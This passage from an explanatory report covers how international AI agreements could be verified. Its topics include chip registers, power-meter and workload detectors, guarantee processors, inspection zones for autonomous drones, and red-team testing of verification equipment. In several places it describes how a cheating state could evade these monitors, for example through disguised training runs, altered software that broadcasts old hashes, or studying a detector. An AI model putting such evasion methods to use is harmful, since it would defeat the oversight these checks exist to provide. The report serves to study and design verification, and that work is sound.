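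Daley extends Coe and Vaynman's argument by describing a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves the other side less certain that the state is complying. Domestic opponents then use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, and those checks increase the fear of spying. Something similar happened in the debate over the test ban. Its opponents argued that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how much it mattered in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

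AI makes secrets harder to protect because better analysis can extract more from the same data. Signed reports about a data centre's work might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and interruptions might show how reliable its chips are. An analyst could combine these reports with data on power use, satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. A verifier could also store the data until it had better AI systems to analyse it, so the inspected party has to consider what rivals may be able to infer years later.

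Even a check that returns only yes or no can leak information if the verifier can choose the questions. If China could repeatedly ask whether a training run had used more than some amount of compute, changing the amount each time, each answer could halve the range of possible values, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The parties could prevent this by allowing a single fixed question, such as whether the run had exceeded 10^25 FLOP. But the date of the answer might still reveal when the run took place. Releasing all answers in a quarterly report would hide the timing better, but the report could come too late to stop a 29-day run.

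Daley would require monitoring to be "filterable", meaning the parties can separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected party must also be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. This is useful evidence that engineers can measure leakage, but the tasks did not include a whole monitoring system under attack by a state. Safeguards inside the system also cannot control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

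Zero-knowledge proofs can provide stronger mathematical guarantees for part of the problem. They let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Under stated assumptions, designers can precisely limit what the proof's messages reveal. These proofs are still too slow for routine use, and even with them, governments would have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

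Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements, but they are more optimistic than Daley about managing it. They rely on modern cryptography and the jointly verified data centre to protect each side's secrets. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. Their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military uses are so hard to separate that inspectors would have to examine both.

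The disagreement is partly about what an agreement would cover. Harack and colleagues are most confident about computations in data centres, where an inspector can check the amount of work without learning its purpose. Vaynman and Volpe focus on whether a system is military or civilian, which requires far more revealing evidence. The INF sensor suggests that Daley's loop can also run in reverse, since a narrower measurement made inspections easier to accept. But that sensor had to identify a large object leaving a single factory. Nobody has yet shown that equipment can identify a secret computation while a state is trying to deceive it.

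## Robots, drones and their parts

The sensor for the INF Treaty could work because a banned missile differed physically from a permitted one, but an autonomous drone may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Such a weapon doesn't have to use AI, and some military drones leave every decision about force to a human operator.

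In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) note that a "semi-autonomous" weapon may already find, track and rank its targets, then wait for a person to give the signal. Making it fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. They consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no such option. They are more hopeful about detecting a serious programme, because a powerful autonomous weapon would probably need extensive testing with its autonomy switched on, and testing on that scale is hard to hide.

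The example agreement covers only large training runs. Suppose the United States and China add a rule that a human must choose every target and order every attack.

### What the machines are made of

Since the software is hard to check, a verifier might try to count the machines or their parts, as it would count AI chips. A small quadcopter has four propeller motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a flight computer. A four-legged robot typically has 12 joint motors and a humanoid has 20 or more, usually with a gear on each motor. Any of these machines may also carry a small AI processor.

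Chinese factories make most small drone motors, but companies in many countries can build them. Similar motors drive electric bicycles, power tools and cooling fans. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted drones in 2025, which would need about 18 million motors at four per drone.

The magnets inside the motors come from far fewer places. The strongest contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to help them withstand heat. China controls 80–90% of the world's rare-earth exports and refining, according to Asia Financial's *China Says It'll Approve Rare Earth Licences For ‘Civilian Use’*. Telegraph India's *China issues first wave of new rare earth licences after Trump–Xi summit* names three large Chinese magnet makers (JL Mag, Ningbo Yunsheng and Zhong Ke San Huan), all of which sell to the car industry. Wind turbines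 and household appliances also use these magnets.

Production is therefore about as concentrated as that of advanced chips, but inspectors would have to account for magnets by weight, as they do for uranium. A small error in weight could hide many drones. Suppose that a plant makes 1,000 tonnes of magnets a year and its books balance to within 0.5%, which leaves up to five tonnes unexplained. If the four motors of a small drone contain 20 grams of magnet in total, that is enough for

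5,000,000 grams ÷ 20 grams = 250,000 drones

Precision gears are easier to count. An electric motor spins fast with little turning force, but a robot's knee has to move slowly with a lot of it, so a gear between them trades speed for force. Two Japanese companies, Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, have long led this market, and Chinese firms such as Leaderdrive now compete with them. The main customers are makers of factory robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, which at six joints each would need more than three million gears. Inspectors could number the gears at the fairly small group of plants that make them and track them from there. But a gear register would cover only some robots and hardly any armed drones, because drone propellers need no such gears and some legged robots use simpler ones that many workshops can make.

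Batteries and cameras are poor choices of parts to count. China's CATL and BYD supplied about 55% of the batteries installed in electric cars in 2024, according to SNE Research, but many other companies make the small cells used in drones, power tools and model aircraft. Sony is the largest maker of image sensors, and most of them go into phones. Inspectors also couldn't tell from a camera whether a human or an AI program controls a drone, because both need one.

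Of the parts in a robot or drone, the small AI processor is the most closely connected with the forbidden behaviour. Nvidia sells a line called Jetson for robots, drones and factory cameras, and a register could track these modules as it would data-centre chips. But a builder who couldn't get a Jetson could use a phone processor instead, since modern ones also include AI circuits and manufacturers ship hundreds of millions of them.

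An agreement could track precision gears and dedicated AI modules individually, and magnets by weight. Those records might show roughly how many large robots a state could build, but not how many of its machines could attack without an order.

### What rare-earth licences show

China's export licences are a real-world test of how much a government can learn by controlling parts. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven medium and heavy rare earths. It announced much wider controls in October, then suspended them after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended that suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The April rules have stayed in force throughout, as UA.News reported in *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions*.

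The licences can reduce exports sharply. Yttrium, which protects turbine blades, is one of the seven metals. Japan received 4,000 kilograms of yttrium oxide from China in September 2026, down from 51,000 a year earlier. The price in Europe rose to about 125 times the price in China, so smuggling it out of China would be profitable.

The licences also show Chinese officials who is buying and for what purpose. At first, exporters needed a licence for every shipment. Large producers can now get general licences, which cover one customer for a year. These are faster but probably give officials less information about each shipment. Beijing says it approves applications for civilian use and will not approve any for foreign military use. Asia Financial cites a report that China planned to vet buyers for ties to American defence contractors. China has suspended, until 27 January 2027, its ban on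 sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. A separate ban on sales to American military users still applies, according to an analyst quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

Investing News Network's *China Issues First Streamlined Rare Earth Export Licenses* reports that magnets need an export licence but assembled parts containing them do not, so Chinese producers increasingly have magnets built into motors before export. Other producers grind the material very finely, which lets them make magnets that work at around 300°F (150°C) without the controlled metals. These magnets are good enough for many appliances, though not always for cars or aircraft. Some producers substituted holmium for restricted metals, and China added holmium to its list of controlled metals in October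 2025, although the suspension has delayed enforcement. An arms control agreement that listed particular materials would need the same kind of revision.

A more basic limitation is that China licenses exports but not domestic use, so American inspectors could not use the files to trace magnets that went from a Chinese plant to a Chinese drone maker. China could learn something about American drones from the files, but mainly because American manufacturers depend on Chinese supplies. The arrangement gives China economic leverage over the United States, but neither country could use it to count the other's weapons.

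### What investigators learn from wreckage

Investigators can also trace the parts of a captured or crashed drone. They photograph the markings on the parts, ask each manufacturer who bought them, and follow the sales from one distributor to the next. In January 2023 CNN reported on a Ukrainian intelligence assessment of an Iranian-made Shahed-136, an attack drone that Russia was using against Ukraine. Of the 52 components the Ukrainians removed, 40 appeared to come from 13 American companies, despite years of American sanctions on Iran.

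The finding shows how little sanctions can do to keep commodity parts out of weapons. The 13 companies may have broken no law, since a manufacturer can legally sell a part to a distributor and never learn who finally bought it. Tracing works best when each part has its own serial number and each seller keeps records, but many cheap components carry only model and batch numbers.

Wreckage has two further weaknesses as evidence of compliance. Investigators can examine only the drones that come down where they can collect them, and only after an attack. And an AI processor in the wreckage shows that the drone could have run a targeting program but does not prove that it chose its own target. Wreckage can still deter cheating because, as Harack and colleagues note, a captured weapon could expose changes its owner made after an inspection.

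### Inspecting only the parts that matter

Mittelsteadt considers how to inspect the inside of an intact weapon. He points out that a drone consists of separate subsystems for navigation, communication, targeting, firing and so on. Inspectors need to know only whether AI can control the functions that the agreement reserves for humans. Other experts had assumed that inspectors would have to examine all of a weapon's software, because an uninspected part might contain an AI program that controls the trigger.

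His method divides the machine into two kinds of area. In a "verification zone", inspectors may examine the code or hardware and trace where its instructions come from. A "quarantine zone" stays closed to inspectors, who assume that it contains AI. If an instruction to fire can reach the weapon from a quarantine zone, the drone fails the inspection. The owner can keep its best algorithms secret by putting them in quarantine zones that have no control over the weapon.

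The owner can separate the zones by leaving out any wire or radio link between them. If the zones need to communicate, a "checkpoint" can filter their messages. Mittelsteadt suggests that a checkpoint might accept target coordinates from an AI navigation system but block any command to fire. The checkpoint's code could be short enough for an inspector to understand, although sending every message through it might slow the weapon down.

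Inspectors who are not allowed to read code could instead look for AI chips and trace what they are wired to. If the weapon-release system has no AI chip and no connection to one, it is probably not under AI control. This reveals less about the design than reading the code would, but Mittelsteadt calls it a blunt tool, best suited to a first inspection to find which machines need a closer look. An ordinary processor can also run AI programs, though more slowly, so the check could miss some AI-controlled machines. He argues that a large drone or vehicle needs fast AI chips to react in time, but that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone.

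He also cited a forecast that within five years 70% of the chips in AI systems would be of a type used only for AI. Inspectors could have recognised AI chips if they had remained a separate kind of part, but phone processors now have AI circuits built in, so finding such a processor in a drone proves little. A drone without an AI chip could also break the rule, because some autonomous weapons don't use AI at all.

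### A drone with a remote operator

Suppose that Chinese inspectors examine an American drone. Its camera system uses AI to pick out vehicles, and a human operator at a ground station decides whether to fire. The two governments have agreed to treat the subsystems as follows:

| Subsystem | Zone | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon release | Verification | Look for AI chips, read the code and trace every incoming connection |
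| Checkpoint | Verification | Confirm which sources may send which instructions |
| Receiver for the operator's commands | Verification | Trace the route from the antenna to the checkpoint |
| Camera and target recognition | Quarantine | Nothing, and assume that it contains AI |
| Navigation, fuel or battery management | Quarantine | Nothing, and assume that it contains AI |

The inspectors open the weapon-release unit and find three connections. One supplies power. Another comes through the checkpoint from the operator's receiver. The third comes straight from the camera computer, and the Americans explain that it carries target coordinates. The inspectors can't confirm this because the computer is in a quarantine zone. The drone fails because the computer might also send a command to fire.

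The Americans reroute the third connection through the checkpoint. The checkpoint now accepts coordinates from the camera computer, but accepts a command to fire only if it is signed with a key at the operator's console. The inspectors read the checkpoint's code and confirm that it rejects an unsigned test command. They can conclude that the AI in the camera system can't fire the weapon by itself.

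The inspectors still don't know that a human is giving the commands. A computer at the ground station could sign them automatically, and everything on board the drone would look the same. Harack and colleagues point out this gap, but add that the rule would still restrict the weapon. A drone that depends on a remote computer has to stay in contact with it, and an enemy can jam the signal. To close the gap, the inspectors would have to extend the verification zone to the operator's console.

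Few existing weapons would be as easy to inspect as this one. Mittelsteadt accepts that the subsystems of existing weapons are often too interconnected to separate, so states might have to introduce the zones gradually as they design new weapons. Letting a rival inspect part of a weapon could also help it find ways to hack the weapon. His report presents the zones as ideas for engineers to investigate and gives no results from an inspection of a real drone.

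### When the software changes

The Americans could alter the checkpoint's code an hour after the inspectors left. A state could send the same update to thousands of drones at once, whereas violating a missile agreement means building or moving something large.

As a safeguard, inspectors can keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new hash on their next visit. If they hash only the verification zone, the Americans can update the navigation software freely. Mittelsteadt also suggests a device on board that would calculate the hash from time to time and broadcast it. But the inspectors would then have to trust the device, since an altered drone might go on sending the old hash.

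He also proposes a sensor that picks up the faint radio waves a computer gives off as it runs. The sensor would learn the usual patterns of the approved software and report any unfamiliar one, without reading the code. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. That result doesn't show how well the method would work on a drone whose owner was trying to deceive the sensor. Ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming can also change the signal, so a drone might set off a false alarm just by flying somewhere new.

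False alarms could be dangerous. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre, warns that a state might improve its software just before a conflict and set off an alert that its rivals mistook for a violation. Lamberth and Scharre suggest putting the approved code in permanent memory or in the circuits, so that changing it would require new hardware. This would also prevent the owner from fixing faults quickly or responding to new enemy tactics.

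Harack and colleagues consider checking the AI model itself. Both sides would watch technicians load an approved model onto the weapon in a secure facility. The weapon would encrypt the model with a key that only its own hardware held, and inspectors could later confirm that the same model was there, possibly even from wreckage. They know of nobody who has built the hardware or facilities for this. Their optimistic guess is that building them might take several years. Each new version would also need a check, and militaries may want to update their models often.

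### Limits on visible features

Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could regulate features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as a drone's size, weight, power, endurance or payload. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether or not a human steered them. Inspectors would only need to look at a drone and weigh it. Cold War negotiators did something similar when they limited or banned whole classes of missile, because rules covering only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify.

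However, such a rule also bans weapons that nobody objected to. Lamberth and Scharre note that states find it easier to give up a weapon before their armed forces rely on it. Armed forces already rely on small piloted drones, as Ukraine's order for 4.5 million shows. Soldiers can also attach explosives to a civilian drone, so a warehouse of unarmed drones would comply with the rule until someone armed them.

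The approach is more promising for large machines. Gubrud and Altmann think it would be straightforward to verify a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles, because most have no room for a crew. A state could use satellites as well as inspectors to look for large uncrewed aircraft and ships. But under such a ban, the United States and China would have to give up armed aircraft that are remotely piloted as well as those that are autonomous.

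States could also limit how much computing power a weapon carries. Harack and colleagues suggest showing that its processor, memory or power supply is too limited for full autonomy. Checking this would require looking inside the weapon. The limit would also have to fall as AI programs became more efficient.

A different kind of rule would cover behaviour that other states can observe. Lamberth and Scharre's example is a rule on how an autonomous warship should act near other vessels. Another navy could see whether the ship followed the rule without knowing anything about its software. This works less well for a drone strike, because an observer on the ground sees the same explosion whether a person or software chose the target. A software update could also change a system's behaviour overnight.

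### Records of who gave the order

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking each attack afterwards. Every operator's console would contain a tamper-proof recorder. They call it a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open to examination. When an operator ordered an attack, the system would save the video and data on the screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record, and the glass box would store only the record's hash and the time of the order.

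Suppose an operator orders a shot at 14:00:00. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box, on the drone, and that box records that the gun fired at 14:00:01. The order of the times is consistent with a human command, and the matching hashes show that this drone was in contact with this console. Inspectors from the treaty organisation visit periodically to collect the hashes and check the boxes. If someone later claims that the drone acted alone, the state can produce the full record of that one attack, and the hash will show whether anyone altered it.

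This protects military secrets much better than opening the weapon, because stolen hashes would reveal almost nothing about how the attacks were carried out. Harack and colleagues say the method needs no speculative technology and probably only minor changes to how data moves through the system. A state could avoid revealing how many drones were flying by combining the hashes from many drones and sending them once a day or once a week.

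No one can tell from the record how much thought the operator gave the decision. An operator who glanced for one second at each target the AI suggested, and approved them all, would leave a perfect record. Gubrud and Altmann therefore want the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. They would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells, where a human would react too slowly, as long as a person supervised them.

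One-way attack drones are another difficulty because the glass box on the drone would be destroyed with it, leaving only the record at the console. An unregistered drone would leave no record. Investigators might notice that no hash matched the time of a strike, but they would first have to establish who launched the drone.

In the companion article *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann combine these records with routine inspections and national intelligence. They expect this to deter cheating because the military benefits of autonomous weapons are "uncertain and hypothetical". That reasoning is harder to maintain now, because activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, although not yet on a large scale, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

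### Millions of machines and many secrets

Sampling helps with large numbers of drones, but less than it does with AI chips. If Ukraine's 4.5 million drones were all on a register, the same sample of about 300 would probably reveal a violation affecting 1% of them. But 1% is 45,000 drones, enough to matter in a war. To detect a violation affecting 4,500 drones, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks, and each might involve opening a weapon and tracing its wiring. By the time they finished, many of the registered drones would have been used up in combat and others would have new software.

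The larger obstacle is military secrecy, because an enemy could use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures, as Harack and colleagues explain. Human investigators would learn something about the state's tactics, staff and equipment even from the records of past attacks. Waiting several years before opening the records might make this disclosure easier to accept, but other states would have less reason to trust a check that came so late.

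Another obstacle to enforcing rules through hardware is that an army is unlikely to accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle. Consumer satellite-navigation receivers already shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide missiles, and a similar control could disable a drone that broke the rules.

Harack and colleagues conclude that detailed rules on mobile AI weapons face severe political barriers. They rate the chances of verifying such rules as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They expect the same effort to make verification possible for computing in data centres. One reason for the difference is that a data centre can stay in one place under continuous monitoring, while a weapon has to move and fight, and its owner needs to hide its weaknesses.

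### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts drew up "elements for an instrument" before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked the conference to use these elements as the basis for a year of negotiations on a binding protocol.

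The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker result. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries had supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block them. Brazil and six other countries had unsuccessfully proposed opening negotiations. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Some observers now want to move the talks out of the convention.

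Even a binding protocol might include little verification. Harack and colleagues report that governments are mostly discussing measures that each state would apply to its own weapons, following its own interpretation of the rules and showing others very little. The debate has also shifted from technical definitions of autonomy to whether a weapon remains under a responsible chain of human command, which an inspector can't establish from the hardware alone.

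A ban can sometimes work without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann point to the bans on blinding lasers and on bullets that expand in the body, which states regularly respect although neither ban has a system for checking compliance. But Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Armies can do without blinding lasers much more easily than they can do without drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio link.

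### Robot parts and data-centre chips

Vaynman and Volpe's idea of distinguishability can be applied to individual parts by asking whether an inspector who finds one can tell if its use is forbidden or permitted. The production shares in the table are published estimates, and the ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Item | Countability | Concentration of production | Distinguishability | Main civilian uses |
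|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre AI chips | High: inspectors can number and count each chip | Very high: TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips | Partial: inspectors may measure the amount of computing, but not its purpose | Commercial AI services and research |
| Small AI processors | Medium: dedicated modules are countable, phone chips are not | Medium: several large suppliers | Low: the same chip can fly a camera drone or choose a target | Phones, cameras, factory machines |
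| Precision gears | Medium to high: inspectors could number them | Fairly high: a few Japanese and Chinese leaders | Low: factory robots use them too | Industrial robots |
| Rare-earth magnets | Low to medium: by weight only | Very high: China has 80–90% of rare-earth exports and refining | Very low | Cars, wind turbines, appliances |
| Motors | Low: tens of millions of cheap units | Medium: mostly Chinese, but many makers | Very low | Electric bicycles, tools, fans |
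| Batteries | Low: interchangeable cells in huge numbers | High for cars, lower for small cells | Very low | Cars, phones, tools |
| Cameras and other sensors | Low: most are in consumer products | Fairly high for image sensors | Very low: human pilots need them too | Phones, cars, security cameras |

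## Judging whether a mechanism is ready for a treaty

Negotiators may have to choose between very different checks. Inspectors could soon begin random audits of a register of chips, for example, while no one has yet built a guarantee processor for a data-centre chip. Negotiators can ask the same questions about both. What size of violation can the check detect, how reliably and how soon? How often does it flag an honest party by mistake? Who has tried to defeat it? What other information does it reveal, and what does it cost?

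The table answers these questions for three mechanisms, using figures from earlier sections.

| Question | Random audit of a register | Power meter on a building | Guarantee processor on every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of violation | 10,000 chips missing from a million | A training run that takes most of a site's AI power | Possibly the work of a single chip |
| Chance of detection | 95% with about 300 checks | At least 87% in a day, even with the hardest disguise tested | Unknown |
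| Delay | Until the next audit | About a day | Short, if the design works |
| False alarms | Broken or misrecorded chips | About 18 a year at 50 sites | Unknown |
| Opponent in tests | None | Disguises the researchers invented, in simulation | None |
| What it reveals | How many chips each site holds | When each site trains models | Only the agreed facts, if the design works |
| Cost | Visits to 50 sites | A meter for each building, plus follow-up | $10–100 million to develop, then perhaps 5% of each chip's price |

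Negotiators have to consider reliability and delay together. An inspector who visits once a year on a random day, and never misses a violation in progress, has only an 8% chance of arriving during a 29-day training run. A daily check with just a 10% chance of noticing the run has a much better chance of catching it before it ends:

1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 0.95, or 95%

This assumes that the chance of detection each day is independent of what happened on earlier days. If a disguise that works on the first day works all month, the chance of detection over the month stays at 10%.

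If a state broke the example agreement once in ten years, the building meters would produce about 180 false alarms for that one violation. The parties would need to agree in advance on a slower, more reliable check to settle each one, or they would soon start ignoring the alarms.

A detection rate is of little use to a negotiator who doesn't know what the evader in the test was able to do. Rahman and Tajdari's training detector, for example, did much worse when the evader could study an earlier version of it, and a state would probably try to get the current version.

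### Twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale

In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-step scale. The scale is based on technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe progress from a basic idea (level 1) to a proven system (level 9).

| Step | Levels | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspections, cloud companies' billing records, export controls |
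| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, Shavit's weight snapshots, guarantee processors, off-switches |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several governments sign, speed limits built into a chip's links |

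Some mechanisms appear on more than one step. For example, power monitoring can already show that a site uses a lot of electricity, but recognising AI training from those readings is a near-term task.

Ansari then asked which mechanisms suit four settings: national regulation, a deal between two states, a treaty among many states with its own inspectors, and voluntary rules within the industry. Six mechanisms form the core of the many-state treaty. Four of them (on-chip metering, proof of how a model was trained, guarantee processors and off-switches) still need R&D. Of the other two, physical inspections can start now and controls on the chip supply chain are near-term.

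National regulators can use simpler tools than treaty inspectors because a government that suspects a cloud company of false reporting can demand its records and take it to court. It can't do this to a foreign state, so treaty inspectors need evidence that is reliable even if the other government is lying. Most of the mechanisms that might provide such evidence have not been built.

For a deal between two states, Ansari favours location checks, remote attestation, export controls and supply-chain controls, several of which are fairly mature. These mostly help establish where chips are and who can get them. The example agreement is also between two states, but it depends on how much computation a training run used, so it needs some less mature mechanisms too.

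The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, made without consulting a panel of experts. Chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Ratings also go out of date quickly, and Ansari's predate the tests of workload detectors against disguised training.

Ansari advises governments not to pass rules that depend on unbuilt mechanisms, because unenforceable rules damage the regulator's credibility. Ansari recommends that they fund the research instead and begin agreeing on common standards for chip registers.

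### How long the missing pieces would take

Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms. Enough chips would carry them about four years after that. If work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

That may be too late to take advantage of today's concentrated chip industry, which lets a few governments insist on new features in almost every advanced chip. Ansari projects that this leverage could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones. Even the fastest development would slightly miss the earlier date, but even the slowest would meet the later one.

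The deadline matters most if one country has to impose the mechanism on others. If the United States and China both wanted it, each could order its own chipmakers to include it. Inspectors would then have more factories to watch as chipmaking spread, but the agreement would still be possible.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They find that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, some of them with existing hardware. For rules on data centres, they expect a serious effort to take a few years.

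Harack and colleagues reach a different answer from Ansari partly because they ask a different question. Ansari rates what has been publicly demonstrated and takes the more cautious view when sources disagree. Harack and colleagues ask what determined governments could build. They make pessimistic assumptions about the cheating party, but their timetable assumes that governments put in the effort.

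The two also involve different equipment. Harack and colleagues' data-centre scheme uses separate monitoring devices, so it doesn't depend on a new generation of AI chips. It also leaves out the off-switches in Ansari's treaty core, which enforce rules rather than verify compliance. Aarne helped write both the longer estimate for on-chip mechanisms and the Oxford report, which suggests that the difference in equipment explains much of the gap.

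The two findings are compatible because most of the missing mechanisms are on Ansari's "requires R&D" step, not the speculative one. They need years of work but perhaps no scientific breakthrough. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) reports that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification.

Governments that wanted an agreement sooner would have to accept more intrusion. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras almost immediately with current technology. IFP expects that a reliable agreement reached today would require either large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. It thinks better verification would let the parties restrict only the most dangerous work.

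### Six layers of evidence

A mechanism does not have to be perfect if others can catch the same violation. Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A complete layer would confirm that declared work was described truthfully and that declared models have the required properties. It would also account for all use of known data centres and show that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

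| Layer | Source of evidence | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip's own signed records | Most direct view of the work | Supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware near the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar readings, with repeated samples of the work | Can be added to existing chips | Estimating how much work a site could have done is unsolved |
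| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking, intercepted messages | Needs no permission | Hard for other countries to verify |

Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent. They expect cheaters to be able to get around the three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on the open problems. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

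Independence matters a great deal. If three checks each miss half of all violations and their failures are unrelated, together they miss

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5%

If anything that defeats one check also defeats the other two, the three together still miss 50%, so the parties gain nothing by paying for the extra two.

Real checks would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 30% of violations exploit a weakness that all three checks share, and that each check still misses half of all violations. Each then misses about 29% of the remaining violations, and the three together miss

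0.30 + 0.70 × 0.29^3 ≈ 0.32, or 32%

A fourth check with the same weakness would lower this only to about 30%. An unrelated check that missed 70% of violations would lower it to 22%, despite being worse on its own than any of the others. A negotiator who already has several kinds of sensor may therefore gain more from a mediocre whistleblower programme than from another good sensor.

All three hardware layers depend on equipment that someone could tamper with in the factory or in the inspected party's building. Taps and sensors both need a trusted cluster to analyse the evidence, so a cheat who compromised that cluster could defeat both. Devices attached to declared chips can't observe a data centre that nobody has found.

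Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on staff, so a state could weaken both by keeping a violation within a small, loyal team and punishing anyone who talked. Intelligence agencies recruit informants from the same staff, but they can also intercept messages or break into computers. Physical measurements share fewer weaknesses with these methods, since falsifying a power reading does not stop an engineer from reporting the falsification. Researchers have not measured how often the different layers of verification would fail together.

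### What serious testing would involve

The Group of Scientific Experts is a model for turning a proposal into something that governments trust. Governments at the disarmament talks in Geneva set it up in 1976 to work out how countries could share seismic recordings to detect nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature twenty years later, and the group kept working through years when a treaty looked unlikely.

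It also ran three large international trials. In 1984, countries exchanged basic measurements from their seismic stations. In 1991, they added full recordings, and in 1995, they began sending data to a prototype international centre. The last trial became the starting point for the treaty's monitoring system. By then, the participants had had years to find out which stations were unreliable and which data formats caused confusion.

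Seismologists could practise on daily earthquakes and on the bombs that the nuclear powers were still exploding. AI researchers can practise on lawful training runs, but they have no comparable supply of real violations, so someone has to stage violations for them to detect.

Testers don't need to stage many violations. If a system catches 59 in a row, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 20 violations of that kind, because 0.95^59 is about 0.05. Showing that false alarms are rare takes longer. To be equally confident that fewer than 0.1% of daily checks raise a false alarm, testers would need about 3,000 daily checks of honest sites with no false alarms. Running that many checks would take more than eight years at a single pilot data centre, or two months across 50 sites.

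IFP proposes a competition to test whether cheating can be caught. Teams would each receive a cluster using less than a megawatt, sign mock agreements about what to run on it, and try out their own monitoring equipment. They could win prizes by breaking an agreement without being caught or by proving that another team had broken one. Simpler challenges would offer prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as recognising a computing job from its power readings. A full pilot data centre would come later, and intelligence agencies would help look for ways to cheat.

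The equipment is expensive. According to IFP, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions. Even that cluster would cost less than the chips for the example agreement's threshold run, which would have cost $310 million in 2025.

A contest among friendly teams would not show how two rival governments would behave, but rivals have tested verification methods together before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. In an AI version, each country could give a referee the size of a training job in a sealed envelope and then run the job. The other country would estimate the size with its own instruments, and the referee would open the envelope to check the estimate. The test could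 use a small cluster and an unimportant model, so neither side would risk much.

### Prototypes and proposals in 2026

Some of this work has begun. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes two current projects in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In one, it is building a system on a rack of Nvidia H200s that records network traffic and repeats some of the computation to check it. To compare the results, the system uses DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues that tolerates small differences between honest runs.

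The start-up Lucid Computing is testing verification equipment on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded "red team" that tries to defeat the equipment controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This gives a negotiator better evidence of how the equipment would fare against an opponent than a developer's own tests could, although the red team has much less money and time than a state. These descriptions come from the developers, and the article gives no results.

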